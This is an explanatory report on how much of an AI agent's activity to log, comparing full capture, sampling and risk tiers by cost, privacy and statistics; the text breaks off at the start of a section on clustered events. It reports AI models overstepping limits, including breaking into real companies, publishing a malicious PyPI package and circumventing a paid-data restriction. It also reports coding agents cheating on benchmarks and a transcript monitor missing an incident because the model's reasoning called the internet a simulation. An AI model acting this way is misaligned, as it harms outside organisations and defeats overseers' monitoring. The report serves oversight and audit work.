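# How much of an AI agent's activity to log: full capture, sampling and risk tiers

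## What agents record and what a logging policy decides

Agent logging means recording what an AI agent does. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a task by using tools, such as those for querying a database, running a command, editing a file or sending an email. One task may take dozens of steps, and a company with many agents may see a million steps in a day. Each step can leave a record of a few hundred bytes (the name of the tool, the time, whether it worked) or many kilobytes (the full input and output). Engineers use these records to find faults, and investigators and auditors use them to establish who did what. But the records also take up storage and gather customers' personal data in one place. A logging policy is the operator's set of rules for which steps to record, in how much detail, and how long to keep the records.

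### One run, step by step

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software around the model, called the runtime, first assembles a list of messages with the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model takes in this list and returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to something outside the model, such as a file, a database or an email service. The runtime carries out the call, appends the result to the list and passes the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its step limit. A run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish.

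For example, a customer tells an online shop's support agent that one of two coffee machines arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent reads the order, which lists two machines at $240 each along with the customer's name and address. It then requests a refund of $480, the price of the whole order. A shop rule blocks the request because refunds above $300 need a person's approval. The agent tries again with $240, for the broken machine only, and the payment system pays it out. The agent then emails the customer that the money is on its way.

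Reading the order is a sensitive read because it fetches personal data. Reading the shop's returns page would have been a routine read. The blocked refund is a denial, meaning an attempted action that a rule, classifier, sandbox or person blocked. The smaller refund and the email are high-impact actions, meaning actions that are hard to reverse, reach outside parties, move money, or change access rights or production systems.

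Logging software commonly stores a run as a tree of spans. A span records one operation, with its start time, end time, status and some context. Each span below the top one points to the operation that started it, and all the spans from one run make up a trace. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a top span that represents the whole run, with the spans below it representing increasingly specific activities. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared formats for this kind of data. In its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the top span is `invoke_agent`, which carries the agent's name and version, a conversation identifier and token counts. The coffee machine run, a very small job, produces ten spans: one `invoke_agent` span, five `chat` spans (one for each time the runtime called the model) and four `execute_tool`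 spans (one for each tool call).

A record of one call can be thin or thick. Here are two possible records of the blocked $480 refund.

| | Metadata record | What a full record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | agent name and version, run ID | the customer's message that started the run |
| Call | `issue_refund`, call ID | order number, amount ($480), stated reason |
| Time | 14:02:11, took 85 ms | |
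| Result | refused | the complete error message that went back to the model |
| Policy decision | | the $300 rule, its version, and the missing approval |
| Context | | the messages the model had in front of it, including the order |

An engineer can use metadata records to count refusals and see which agents run into them, but needs the full record to see that this agent asked for twice the price of the broken machine.

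Common tools record little by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says an `execute_tool` span should carry the tool's name, the call's identifier and the class of any error. The arguments and the result are opt-in and come with a warning about sensitive content. Even with both switched on, the record is incomplete, because the April 2026 version has no field for the policy decision. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a company newsletter, makes this its main complaint, arguing that the conventions suit developers looking for bugs but don't show auditors whether anyone authorised an action. The complaint seems factually correct, but the conventions were still marked as under development, and OpenTelemetry has since moved them to their own repository, so the gap may close.

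Individual products can go further. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, documents tool records that include an "accept" or "reject" decision and its source, such as a configuration setting. Cowork, one of the company's agents, exports only metadata unless an administrator turns content on. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, lists separate switches in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for logging user prompts, tool inputs and tool results, all off by default. An operator who never chooses a logging depth will therefore get only metadata.

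### Debugging telemetry and audit records

Engineers use debugging telemetry to find out why software goes wrong. An audit record has to prove what happened and who allowed it, perhaps years later and to somebody who distrusts the operator. The same data can be used for both, but they differ in what data can safely be missing.

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of debugging, also about refunds, in which several agents share the job. One agent checks whether the customer is eligible and passes on its verdict with a field named `reason`, but the refund service expects `refund_reason_code`. The refund call fails a third of a second later. The error status is on the refund call, but an engineer can trace the fault to the previous step because the log also kept the field names that the eligibility agent produced. One such trace is enough to diagnose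 the fault. If the fault is systematic, it will recur with the next refund, so an operator who keeps only one trace in ten would still find it, but later.

Metadata is good for finding calls that failed, but much less useful for finding calls that succeeded and should not have been made. In another of their examples, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment, but to keep the old one until a new slot is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot, yet every call returns a success code. The sequence of tool names reveals the mistake only to a reader who also has the patient's instruction, which is content rather than metadata. An expenses agent that files a sightseeing tour as a conference activity is even harder to catch, because the right tools ran in the right order.

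An audit record needs content for the same reason, but it must also cover the particular event in dispute and be hard to alter. If the shop and the customer disagree about the $240, a sample that contains only some other customer's refund can't settle the dispute. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the usual ways to protect records from alteration: append-only storage, chains in which each record includes a digest of the previous one so that later edits show, and copies of these digests in a public log. Without these protections, an attacker who takes over an agent could erase the evidence. The cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology counts the integrity of audit trails among the open gaps and calls for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with.

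The same work describes a security risk of thorough logging. A complete log may contain the whole task, the model's intermediate reasoning, personal data the agent fetched and details of its access credentials. Anyone who steals the log gets all of this at once, so recording everything when in doubt is less cautious than it sounds.

### The choices a policy makes

For each kind of call, a logging policy specifies whether to record it, in how much detail, and how long to keep the record. The policy can set a probability of recording each call, called the sampling rate. The simplest choice of detail is between recording only metadata and keeping a full record. The operator deletes the record at the end of its retention period.

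Logging too little is harder to correct than logging too much. An operator can later reduce a full record to metadata or delete it early, but cannot recover content that was never logged. Reducing or deleting the record may not be enough, however, once somebody has copied the data.

An operator can sample a run's content at a different rate from its spans and keep the two for different lengths of time. For production systems where volume or sensitive data is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and leaving only a reference to it on the span, which lets the operator set different access rules for the two. It also advises that if the operator has set up a routine for uploading content, the routine should run whether or not sampling keeps the span.

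Recording is also separate from reading. A company can record every call in full and look at none of it until a complaint arrives, or it can have an automated monitor check each call as it happens and keep nothing. An experiment in *Agent System Operations*, by Wang and colleagues, shows how much the reading matters. It used 32 small tasks, some of them about processing orders, and ran each three times, with a mistake planted in 72 of the 96 runs. The logging was the same in every setting and covered messages, tool calls, results, errors and snapshots of the state. When a repair step began only after a final check had failed, half of the runs ended correct and free of unsafe operations. When a monitor followed the trace during the run and could interrupt, the share rose to 85.4%. The monitor caught all 72 mistakes, but planted mistakes can be conspicuous, so the rate in ordinary use would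 probably be lower. A logging policy governs only the recording, but it limits what later readers can find.

Operators can combine the choices in a few basic ways:

- Under uniform capture, the operator records every call in full and keeps all the records equally long.
- Under uniform sampling, every call or run has the same chance of a full record, whether the system decides when the trace begins (head sampling) or after it has ended (tail sampling).
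- Under tiered capture, the operator sorts calls into classes, or tiers, and gives each tier its own depth, sampling rate and retention period.

This report compares logging policies by coverage, the share of a given kind of event that has a full record. A uniform 10% sample has an expected coverage of 10% for refunds and for views of the returns page. Risk tiers let the operator set coverage separately for each.

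### What existing systems log

Risk tiers only work if the logs contain the facts that distinguish one tier from another. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026 on how agent logs are produced and used. It compares 16 logging approaches on ten yes-or-no criteria, grouped by where a system logs, what it logs and how.

"Where" covers the whole run, individual calls to a model or tool, and the traffic between agents or between an agent and other components. Existing systems are good at recording individual calls and linking them to their run. They record handovers less consistently, because a record of what each agent did does not by itself show that one passed the task to the other.

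Most approaches put the logger inside the agent's own software. AgentTrace, for example, wraps the agent's Python methods so that each one leaves a record when it runs. A smaller group logs from outside. AgentSight attaches probes to the operating system's kernel and to the library that encrypts network traffic, and another design routes all calls to external tools through a shared gateway. Few approaches combine inside and outside logging. An inside logger can record which task a call belongs to. An outside logger also catches activity that the agent's software fails to report, but someone then has to work out which agent and which step each event belongs to. Outside logging also suits audit records because a compromised agent has a harder time reaching the log.

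Under "what", the approaches commonly record inputs, outputs, timing, token counts and the state of the run, but few record reasoning or permissions. According to the survey, three of the 16 approaches record permission information. One links each action to the authorisation and chain of delegation behind it, another stores access-related attributes with its telemetry, and a third keeps the agent's identity and the path of its run so that a policy can judge the next action. The third only loosely qualifies, because an agent's identity alone does not count under the survey's criterion.

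Permissions are rarely recorded because somebody has to attach them to actions deliberately, whereas a logger can capture inputs, outputs and timings automatically as the software runs. If nobody records the permission, anyone analysing the log later can only guess at it. This matters for tiered capture because a policy of keeping every denial can't work if the logger doesn't distinguish a refusal from a crash. An operator should check that it does before debating sampling rates.

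The survey argues that more data does not guarantee sufficient evidence, and that the field has yet to determine the smallest set of records needed for a given purpose. It proposes experiments that withhold one type of record at a time to see which analyses fail. Until those results exist, a logging policy rests partly on judgement.

### An illustrative fleet

We compare the schemes using a hypothetical company whose many agents, including the support agent, together make 50,000 runs and 1,000,000 tool calls a day. A full record takes 20 KB, forty times the 0.5 KB of a metadata record.

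| Kind of call (assumed figures) | Calls per day | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| High-impact actions | 8,000 | 0.8% | paying out a refund |
| Denials | 5,000 | 0.5% | a refund above the limit |
| Reversible writes | 187,000 | 18.7% | adding a note to a support ticket |
| Sensitive reads | 50,000 | 5.0% | opening an order with a name and address |
| Routine reads | 750,000 | 75.0% | looking up the returns page |
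| All calls | 1,000,000 | 100% | |

Each call counts once, and a refused call counts as a denial whatever the agent was attempting. The figure of 8,000 high-impact actions is based on Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of tool calls look irreversible. The other figures are round assumptions, and a real fleet's may differ considerably.

The average run in this fleet has 20 calls: 15 routine reads, one sensitive read, three or four reversible writes, and occasionally another type of call. At most 16% of runs contain a high-impact action, and at most 10% contain a denial. The coffee-machine run is far from typical because its four calls include two high-impact actions and a denial.

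## What it costs to record everything

Full capture of the illustrative fleet produces 20 GB of records a day, or 7.3 TB a year. If the operator can store and search them cheaply, sampling only adds work. At list prices from autumn 2026, the cost ranges from under $200 to more than $11,000 a month, mostly because sellers bill by different measures.

### List prices for the fleet

The cheapest place to store the records is object storage, a cloud service that holds files without making their contents easy to search. Amazon S3's standard class costs $0.023 per GB per month, according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud spending. At that price, storing the first month's 600 GB costs about $14 a month. If the operator deletes nothing, the monthly charge reaches about $170 by the end of the year, and the first year costs about $1,000 in total.

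Storing the records as many small files can double this cost. In a worked example in its *Amazon S3* price list, AWS charges $0.005 per 1,000 writes. At that rate, writing each of the million daily records as its own file costs $150 a month, while writing one file per run costs $7.50. Small files also reduce the savings from S3's cheaper storage classes. Several of these classes bill any file under 128 KB as 128 KB, so a 20 KB record is billed at more than six times its size, and two archive classes add 40 KB of overhead to every file. A file with all the records of an average run is about 400 KB, which is above the minimum and large enough to make the overhead minor.

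An engineer also needs an index to find one refund among millions of records. Observability services take in and index records, and provide tools to search and chart them. Most count spans. If the model calls one tool at a time, the fleet's average run of 20 tool calls produces 42 spans: one for the run, 20 for the tool calls and 21 for the model calls. The fleet therefore produces 63 million spans in a 30-day month, half of them for model calls.

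Sentry's *Pricing & Billing* lists spans at $2 per million on its Team plan and $4 on its Business plan, after the first five million. Honeycomb counts each span as one event, and its *2026 Pro Plan Changes* lists a price of $3 per million events. Datadog's *Pricing* lists two products that could hold the fleet's records. Its log service charges $0.10 per GB taken in and $1.70 per million records indexed. Agent Observability charges only for model calls, at $160 a month for the first 100,000 and $3.50 for every further 10,000 on an annual contract.

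| Service | What the seller counts | The fleet's month | Cost per month |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| S3, standard class | GB stored | 600 GB added | $14, rising to $168 after a year |
| Datadog logs | GB taken in and records indexed | 600 GB, 30 million tool calls | $111 |
| Sentry | spans | 63 million | $116 to $232, plus the plan's base fee |
| Honeycomb | spans | 63 million | about $189 |
| Datadog Agent Observability | model calls | 31.5 million | $11,150 |

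The Honeycomb figure is approximate because the company sells its plans in steps. Until July 2026 the rate was $1.30 per million, which would have made the bill $82.

Datadog's Agent Observability costs a hundred times as much as its log service for the same fleet. It displays each run as a tree and includes tools for scoring the agents' output, which a plain log service lacks. Both products keep records searchable for 15 days by default, compared with 60 at Honeycomb. Extending Agent Observability's retention to 90 days costs an extra $9 per 10,000 model calls, or about $28,000 a month for this fleet.

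How much an operator can save by logging less also depends on what the seller charges for. Sentry and Honeycomb charge the same for a span with 20 KB of content as for an empty one, so reducing most records to metadata saves nothing with either. Dropping the spans of routine reads saves nothing on Agent Observability, because tool spans are free. Cutting content saves money with sellers that charge by the gigabyte, such as Elastic, whose prices start at $0.09 per GB taken in and $0.019 per GB kept for a month. But full capture of this fleet would cost only about $65 on Elastic in the first month.

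All these figures assume that the logger stores each message once. The model receives the whole message list at every step, so a logger that copies the list each time stores the early messages repeatedly. If every step adds the same amount, the copies from a run of 20 tool calls take up about ten times as much space as the messages themselves. The S3 charge after a year would then be about $1,800 a month instead of $168. An operator should check for this before concluding that the agents produce too much data.

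### Comparison with the model bill

Sentry's blog post *Sample AI traces at 100% without sampling everything* estimates that a typical agent run costs 2 to 15 cents in model fees. At 50,000 runs a day, that is $30,000 to $225,000 a month. Every option in the table except Agent Observability costs less than 1% of the lower figure.

Agent Observability costs 37% of the lower estimate of the fleet's model bill and 5% of the higher one. The 37% is misleading because Sentry's typical run makes three model calls and the fleet's average run makes 21. Per call, Sentry's estimate is 0.7 to 5 cents and Datadog charges 0.035 cents, so a fairer range is roughly 1% to 5%. The fleet's model bill is therefore probably well above $30,000. Even so, somebody in the company will ask about spending $11,150 a month on Agent Observability.

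### The dispute over sampling

Honeycomb's *Avoid Sampling Gen AI Telemetry* advises customers who need to cut data volume to keep every trace of AI activity and sample their other software instead. Honeycomb reasons that each AI span matches a model call the customer has already paid for, so the number of records can grow only if the model bill does. Sentry gives the same advice and adds that one agent run can't stand in for another, because runs may involve different decisions, tools and data, while requests for the same web page are nearly identical. Its post describes a production agent sampled at 10%, where the spans needed to debug a failed tool call were missing. For customers who cannot afford to keep everything, Sentry's *Sampling Strategies* suggests keeping fewer traces but still logging a few facts about every model call.

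Both companies charge by the span, so they earn more when customers follow this advice, but their arithmetic is sound. Sentry says model calls cost 10 to 100 times as much as monitoring them. At its own list prices, the gap is even larger. The nine spans it assumes for a typical run cost at most 0.004 cents, less than 1/500 of the cost of a 2-cent run.

But a low price relative to the model bill does not make the records worth buying. It is more useful to compare what sampling would save with what it would cost to run. At Honeycomb's rate, keeping one run in ten would save this fleet about $170 a month, which would barely cover the staff time needed to agree on the scheme. On Agent Observability, the same sample would save about $9,900 a month, enough to make sampling worth considering.

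tianpan.co's *Agent Trace Sampling*, a blog article, makes the case against keeping everything. It begins with a team whose bill for traces rose from $12,000 in November to $81,000 in March, and which still struggled to find a failure because it was buried under twenty million successful spans. The article neither names the team nor gives a source. If twenty million spans were the whole month's volume, the team paid about $4,000 per million, over a thousand times Honeycomb's rate and nearly twelve times what Datadog charges for model calls. More likely the volume was larger. At Datadog's rate, $81,000 buys about 230 million model calls, seven times the fleet's number, so a bill of that size is possible for a bigger company on an expensive plan.

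The article makes a sounder point about large traces. It describes a typical agent trace as having 200 spans, which exposes a gap in Honeycomb's reasoning. The filter Honeycomb recommends keeps an entire trace if any span in it belongs to an AI conversation, so it also keeps ordinary database queries and web requests that match no model call. At 200 spans a run, the fleet would produce 300 million spans a month and pay about $900 at Honeycomb's rate or $550 to $1,100 at Sentry's. These bills are several times larger than before, but still under 4% of the low estimate for the model calls. tianpan.co also estimates that a small server running open-source tracing software can take in five million spans a day for $50 to $80 a month, before staff time. This somewhat weakens the article's case, since the fleet produces only 2.1 million a day without the larger traces.

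Indexing charges matter little here. They make up $51 of the fleet's $111 on Datadog's log service.

A full store has more traces to search through, but a rule that selects which traces to keep can also find them in a full store. The article proposes keeping every trace with an error, a refusal or an unusually high cost, along with 1% to 10% of the routine successes. If a failure has none of these labels, a small random sample leaves fewer traces to search but discards most such failures along with the successes.

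An operator can reduce crowding by indexing fewer logs while still recording everything. Datadog's $0.10 per GB charge includes copying logs to the customer's own S3 storage, and Datadog indexes only the logs the customer selects. The fleet could archive everything for $60 a month plus the S3 charge, and index a tenth of it for another $5. Searching older records in the archive costs $0.10 per compressed GB scanned, plus the normal indexing price for the records that match. It also takes longer, so it suits disputes and audits better than an outage in progress.

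Paying for full capture doesn't guarantee it. Sentry drops all data beyond a customer's budget for the rest of the billing cycle. If a customer on one of Honeycomb's smaller plans exceeds its limit two months in a row and doesn't correct this within ten days of a warning, Honeycomb accepts a random 10% of events and rejects the rest, so the operator gets a uniform sample it didn't choose. A runaway agent could use up the allowance in the month when the records matter most, although Honeycomb exempts some short bursts from its count.

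### Privacy and access

A full log can do harm if it leaks, and storage prices don't include that risk. The fleet makes 50,000 sensitive reads a day, so a year of full capture puts the content of about 18 million reads in one place. If the logger copies the whole message list at every step, an address fetched early in a run also appears in the record of each later call. With one sensitive read at a random point in every run, about half of the fleet's records would then contain personal data, though sensitive reads are only 5% of its calls. Deleting the record of the original read would leave the other copies in place.

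Operators can buy software that looks for personal data and removes it. Datadog listed its scanner at $0.30 per GB in March 2026, or $180 a month for the fleet, more than the log service itself. Agent Observability includes scanning, with an allowance of 1 GB per 10,000 model calls, far more than this fleet needs. Scanners probably do best with data in a fixed format, such as card numbers. A customer's remark about an illness or a divorce has no such format and is harder to catch.

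Somebody must also decide who may open the records and check who did. Datadog's Audit Trail, which logs what people do in a customer's account, costs 2% of the customer's spending, so it adds about $2 a month to the log service or $220 to Agent Observability. The cost of staff time is harder to estimate. An engineer debugging a slow tool rarely needs customers' addresses, but someone investigating a disputed refund probably does, and handling each exception takes staff time. Storing content apart from the spans, as OpenTelemetry recommends, at least lets the operator give most engineers access to only the spans.

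The cost of a breach depends on the data, the law and the customers, so it has no list price, but storing less data limits it. Cutting retention from a year to 30 days would save this fleet only about $154 a month on S3, but would reduce the number of sensitive reads on file from 18 million to 1.5 million. For a company of this size, privacy is a much better reason than storage cost to keep less.

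### The cost of reading the records

Having a model read the records costs far more than storing them. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) found that auditing every action used 47.8k tokens a run. Auditing only selected actions reduced that to 14.6k, but detection fell from 81.5% to 72.8%.

Sentry lists Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, auditing every action costs 10 to 17 cents a run, depending on the discount for text the model has already processed, which is about as much as Sentry estimates for the run itself. For the whole fleet, that comes to $154,000 to $249,000 a month, roughly a thousand times the S3 charge after a year. Auditing only selected actions would cost $51,000 to $78,000 a month. A full audit with a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5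 Flash, would cost $7,000 to $12,000 a month but might detect less.

These figures are rough and probably low, because the test runs had about eight actions each, while the fleet's average run has 20 tool calls. Newer models will also have different prices. But no plausible correction would make reading the logs as cheap as storing them.

An operator short of money should cut spending on reviewing logs before cutting spending on recording. Selective auditing still depends on a good log, because the auditing model receives the agent's recent records as context when it examines an action. An action that nobody thought worth auditing may explain a later one.

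People read more slowly than models, so the order in which they see the records matters even more. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) tested a way of choosing that order without telling the software what misconduct looks like. A model first summarises each action, leaving out details specific to the task. The software then places similar summaries near each other on a map and compares groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same tasks. Actions that are common in one group and rare in the others go to the top of the reviewer's list.

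The tests covered about 63,000 actions by coding agents on three sets of tasks. In each set, some agents had cheated, for example by copying the answer from a project's saved history. The table gives the average position of the first confirmed case of cheating in the reviewer's list.

| Set of tasks | Hodoscope | Random order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

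The gap was widest on ImpossibleBench, where only 1.1% of the actions were misconduct. On Commit0, the method revealed a flaw unknown to the benchmark's maintainers. After they fixed it, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

Targeted selection of this kind needs complete records because it can only rank actions whose content was kept. Recurring patterns can survive some sampling, and the tests themselves used a random half of each group's actions. Rare patterns are more easily lost. In the SWE-bench set, 79 of one model's 4,006 actions involved reading the project's history, and a 10% sample would leave about eight of them. Even with a complete log, the method is weak on one-off cases and needs a sensible group for comparison. It also has a model read every action once to summarise it. At about four characters a token and Gemini 2.5 Flash's price, the input for the fleet would cost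 roughly $750 a day. Instead of running the method continuously, an operator might run it on one week's records after changing models, provided those records were kept.

### When full capture is simpler

With full capture, nobody has to decide in advance which calls matter, and no call is lost because a rule misclassified it. This simplicity is worth the expense until sampling would save more than it costs to maintain. If maintaining a sampling scheme takes $2,000 of staff time a month, a 10% sample would save that much at Honeycomb's rate only for a fleet about twelve times the size of this one. At Agent Observability's rate, it would do so for a fleet a fifth of the size.

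For most fleets up to this size, recording everything is the simpler choice if the seller charges by the gigabyte or the span and the logger doesn't keep copying the same messages. The operator also needs a plan with enough spare capacity that the seller won't drop records in a busy month. Reading the logs should be budgeted separately, since having a strong model check every action could cost more than running the agents.

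Full capture is easy to justify for an agent that edits code in a test environment or answers questions from public pages. For the support agent, which opens customers' orders, it is reasonable only if the operator can remove or restrict access to the personal data and delete it on time. An operator who can't do that should record less of the sensitive content, even when storage costs almost nothing.

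## What a uniform sample shows and what it misses

An operator who decides against full capture often starts with uniform sampling, because it requires no judgement about which calls matter. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) describes head sampling at a fixed rate, such as 5%, as a common form. The operator can then estimate how often common events happen, but will usually have no record of the rare ones.

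### Estimating a common error rate

Suppose the operator keeps full records of a random 1% of the fleet's calls, or 10,000 a day, and agents send a wrong argument in 5% of calls, such as the price of a whole order when only one item broke. A reviewer would find about 500 such calls in a day's sample, though the number would vary by chance. The standard error measures this variation. For a share p in a sample of n records, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which here is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points. On about 95% of days, the estimate will fall within two standard errors of the true rate, between 4.6% and 5.4%.

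This is precise enough for most purposes. If a new model version raised the rate from 5% to 6%, the operator would probably notice within a day. The precision depends on the number of sampled records and hardly at all on the total number of calls, so a company with ten times as many calls could get the same precision from a 0.1% sample. But halving the standard error takes four times as many records, so going from a 1% sample to a 10% sample only reduces it from 0.22 to 0.07 percentage points.

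Sampling saves more on reading logs than on storing them. Having a strong model audit 1% of the runs would cost $1,500 to $2,500 a month, compared with $150,000 to $250,000 for the whole fleet. The sample is useful for finding mistakes that show only in the content, since metadata records of every call already give an exact count of error codes.

Estimates are less precise for one part of the fleet than for the whole. Only about 80 of the 10,000 sampled calls are high-impact actions. If 5% of such actions go wrong, the standard error is 2.4 points, and the estimate could easily come out at 2% or 8%. The operator could sample high-impact actions at a higher rate, but would then have to correct any fleet-wide estimate for the unequal rates. *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (Ertl, 2021) addresses this problem for traces with some spans missing.

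### The chance of catching a rare event

A sampler with rate s skips any given event with probability 1 − s. If it samples each event independently, it skips all of k events with probability (1 − s)^k. The capture probability, which is the chance that it keeps at least one of the k events, is therefore 1 − (1 − s)^k.

If a fault occurs ten times a day among the fleet's million calls, a 1% sample has a 0.99^10, or 0.904, chance of missing all ten, so the operator has no full record of the fault on about 90% of days.

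| Number of events | 1% sample | 5% sample | 10% sample | 50% sample |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

tianpan.co's *Sampling Bias in Agent Traces* gives a rule of thumb that a 1% sample needs about 100 occurrences of a failure before a team can expect one example. That is right as an average, but after 100 occurrences the team still has a 37% chance of having no example. To be 95% sure of one, it needs about 300 occurrences, which takes a month for a fault that happens ten times a day. Even a 50% chance takes a week, and by then the fault has happened 70 times.

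Uniform sampling gives every run the same chance of selection, so on average failures make up the same share of the sample as of the fleet's runs. The article is therefore mistaken, at least about uniform sampling, when it says that samples are biased against failures and that sampling more would raise the bill without changing this. The problem is scarcity. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) warns, more accurately, that sampling may leave very few examples of edge cases. A higher rate does help with this. For the fault that happens ten times a day, going from 1% to 10% raises the chance of capturing at least one example that day from 9.6% to 65%. But this is wasteful, because nearly all the extra records show routine calls.

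### What an empty sample rules out

Suppose a reviewer reads all 10,000 sampled calls and finds no case of an agent emailing an order to the wrong customer. The error could still be happening fairly often. If a share p of all calls has this error, the chance of finding none in n records is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The convention is to find the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Setting e^(−np) to 0.05 gives np = 3.0, so p = 3/n.

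If a uniform sample of 10,000 records from a day's million calls contains no misdirected emails, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that agents misdirected no more than about 300 emails that day. This follows from the rule of three, which sets the upper limit on the error rate at 3 divided by the sample size, or 0.03% here.

Looking only at high-impact actions doesn't lower the limit on how many mistakes could have been missed. The sample has about 80 of these actions, so if none is a mistake, the mistake rate could still be as high as 3/80, or 3.75%, which is again 300 of the 8,000 actions. In general, when a sample contains no mistakes, the limit is about 3/s, where s is the sampling rate, whatever the size of the group. Sampling 10% of actions would reduce it to about 30. A company might not mind 300 faulty lookups of its returns page, but 300 private orders sent to strangers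 would be a serious breach.

A longer period without finding a case lowers the upper limit on the daily average. After 30 such days, the operator has reviewed 300,000 records and the limit is 10 events a day. That still allows 300 events over the month, all of which could have happened in one afternoon. The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every case in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only half, the limits double.

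### Investigating a single event

Randomly chosen records are interchangeable for estimating a rate, but an investigation, such as the dispute over the $240 refund, requires the record of one particular event. A 1% sample has only a 1% chance of containing that record.

*Mint* (2024) reports that one tracing system at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, produced 18.6 to 20.5 petabytes of traces a day. About 27% of engineers' queries found nothing because the sampling strategy had discarded the trace. With a uniform 1% sample, 99% of queries about particular traces would find nothing. Sampling methods often use rules to keep valuable traces, but engineers can't predict which ones they will need. These traces came from ordinary software, and agent runs vary more, so such rules would probably be even harder to write for agents.

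The investigator also needs the other calls in the run. *The Benefit of Hindsight* points out that engineers can do little with a fragment of a trace, because they lose the end-to-end view. If the operator samples each call separately at 1%, the chance of keeping both the blocked $480 request and the successful $240 one is 1 in 10,000. Sampling whole runs at the same rate raises the chance to 1 in 100.

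### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

In July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic searched its own records for similar rare events involving Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. In the relevant tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden data. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

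The review found three incidents in six runs:

- In four runs of the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

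The affected organisations had not detected any of this, so Anthropic could not have relied on complaints to find it.

In August, Anthropic was gathering transcripts (the complete records of runs) for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It found that the July scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

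Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of subagents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, or one in 69 million transcripts.

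Anthropic did not sample these records, but the capture formula shows what would probably have happened if the company had kept only a uniform sample of runs.

| Hypothetical sample of runs | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance of holding any of the seven runs | 6.8% | 52% | 99.2% |
| Chance of holding a run from all four incidents | almost zero | 0.03% | 12% |

A 10% sample would have held 48 million transcripts, but Anthropic would have had only slightly more than a 50% chance of capturing any of the seven runs. If it had captured one, that would most likely have been an Opus 4.7 run, which would have contained no information about the package on PyPI. If a search of a 1% sample had found no incidents, the 95% upper limit from the rule of three would still have been about 300 such runs in the full set.

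Although the records were complete, the AI agent that Anthropic used in its July scan missed some of the relevant transcripts, including the one from the January run. Anthropic could correct the omission because it still had the transcript months later. With a 10% sample, there would have been a 90% chance that the transcript was not kept.

A reviewer can also fail to recognise an incident in a sampled transcript. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, a model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the PyPI run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, apparently because Mythos 5's written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half. The chance of finding a given incident is therefore the sampling rate multiplied by the chance that the reviewer recognises it. With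 a 10% sample and a reviewer who recognises half of such runs, the chance of finding at least one of the seven falls from 52% to 30%.

Anthropic has also reduced its dependence on later searches. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for escape attempts as they happen, blocks the tool call and alerts a person. Such a classifier only works for behaviour somebody has thought to look for.

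The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the episode as evidence that it is expensive for a company to learn what its models have done. The article gives no cost, but at the earlier estimate of 10 to 17 cents per audited run, the second stage would cost roughly $0.9 million to $1.6 million, and reading all 481 million transcripts would cost roughly $48 million to $82 million. The true figures could be very different, because the estimate comes from short test runs and the seven incident runs each took 10 to 34 hours. Still, the difference between the two costs explains why Anthropic used a cheap filter first.

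A search also covers only what it was designed to find. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a restriction on paid data. These cases are consistent with the September result, which ruled out only incidents of similar or greater severity. A company that wants to study a different kind of behaviour has to search again, and it can only search the records it kept.

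### Events that come in clusters

The capture formula assumes that the sampler makes a separate decision about each event. It holds even if the events are related, but it fails when a single decision covers several of them.

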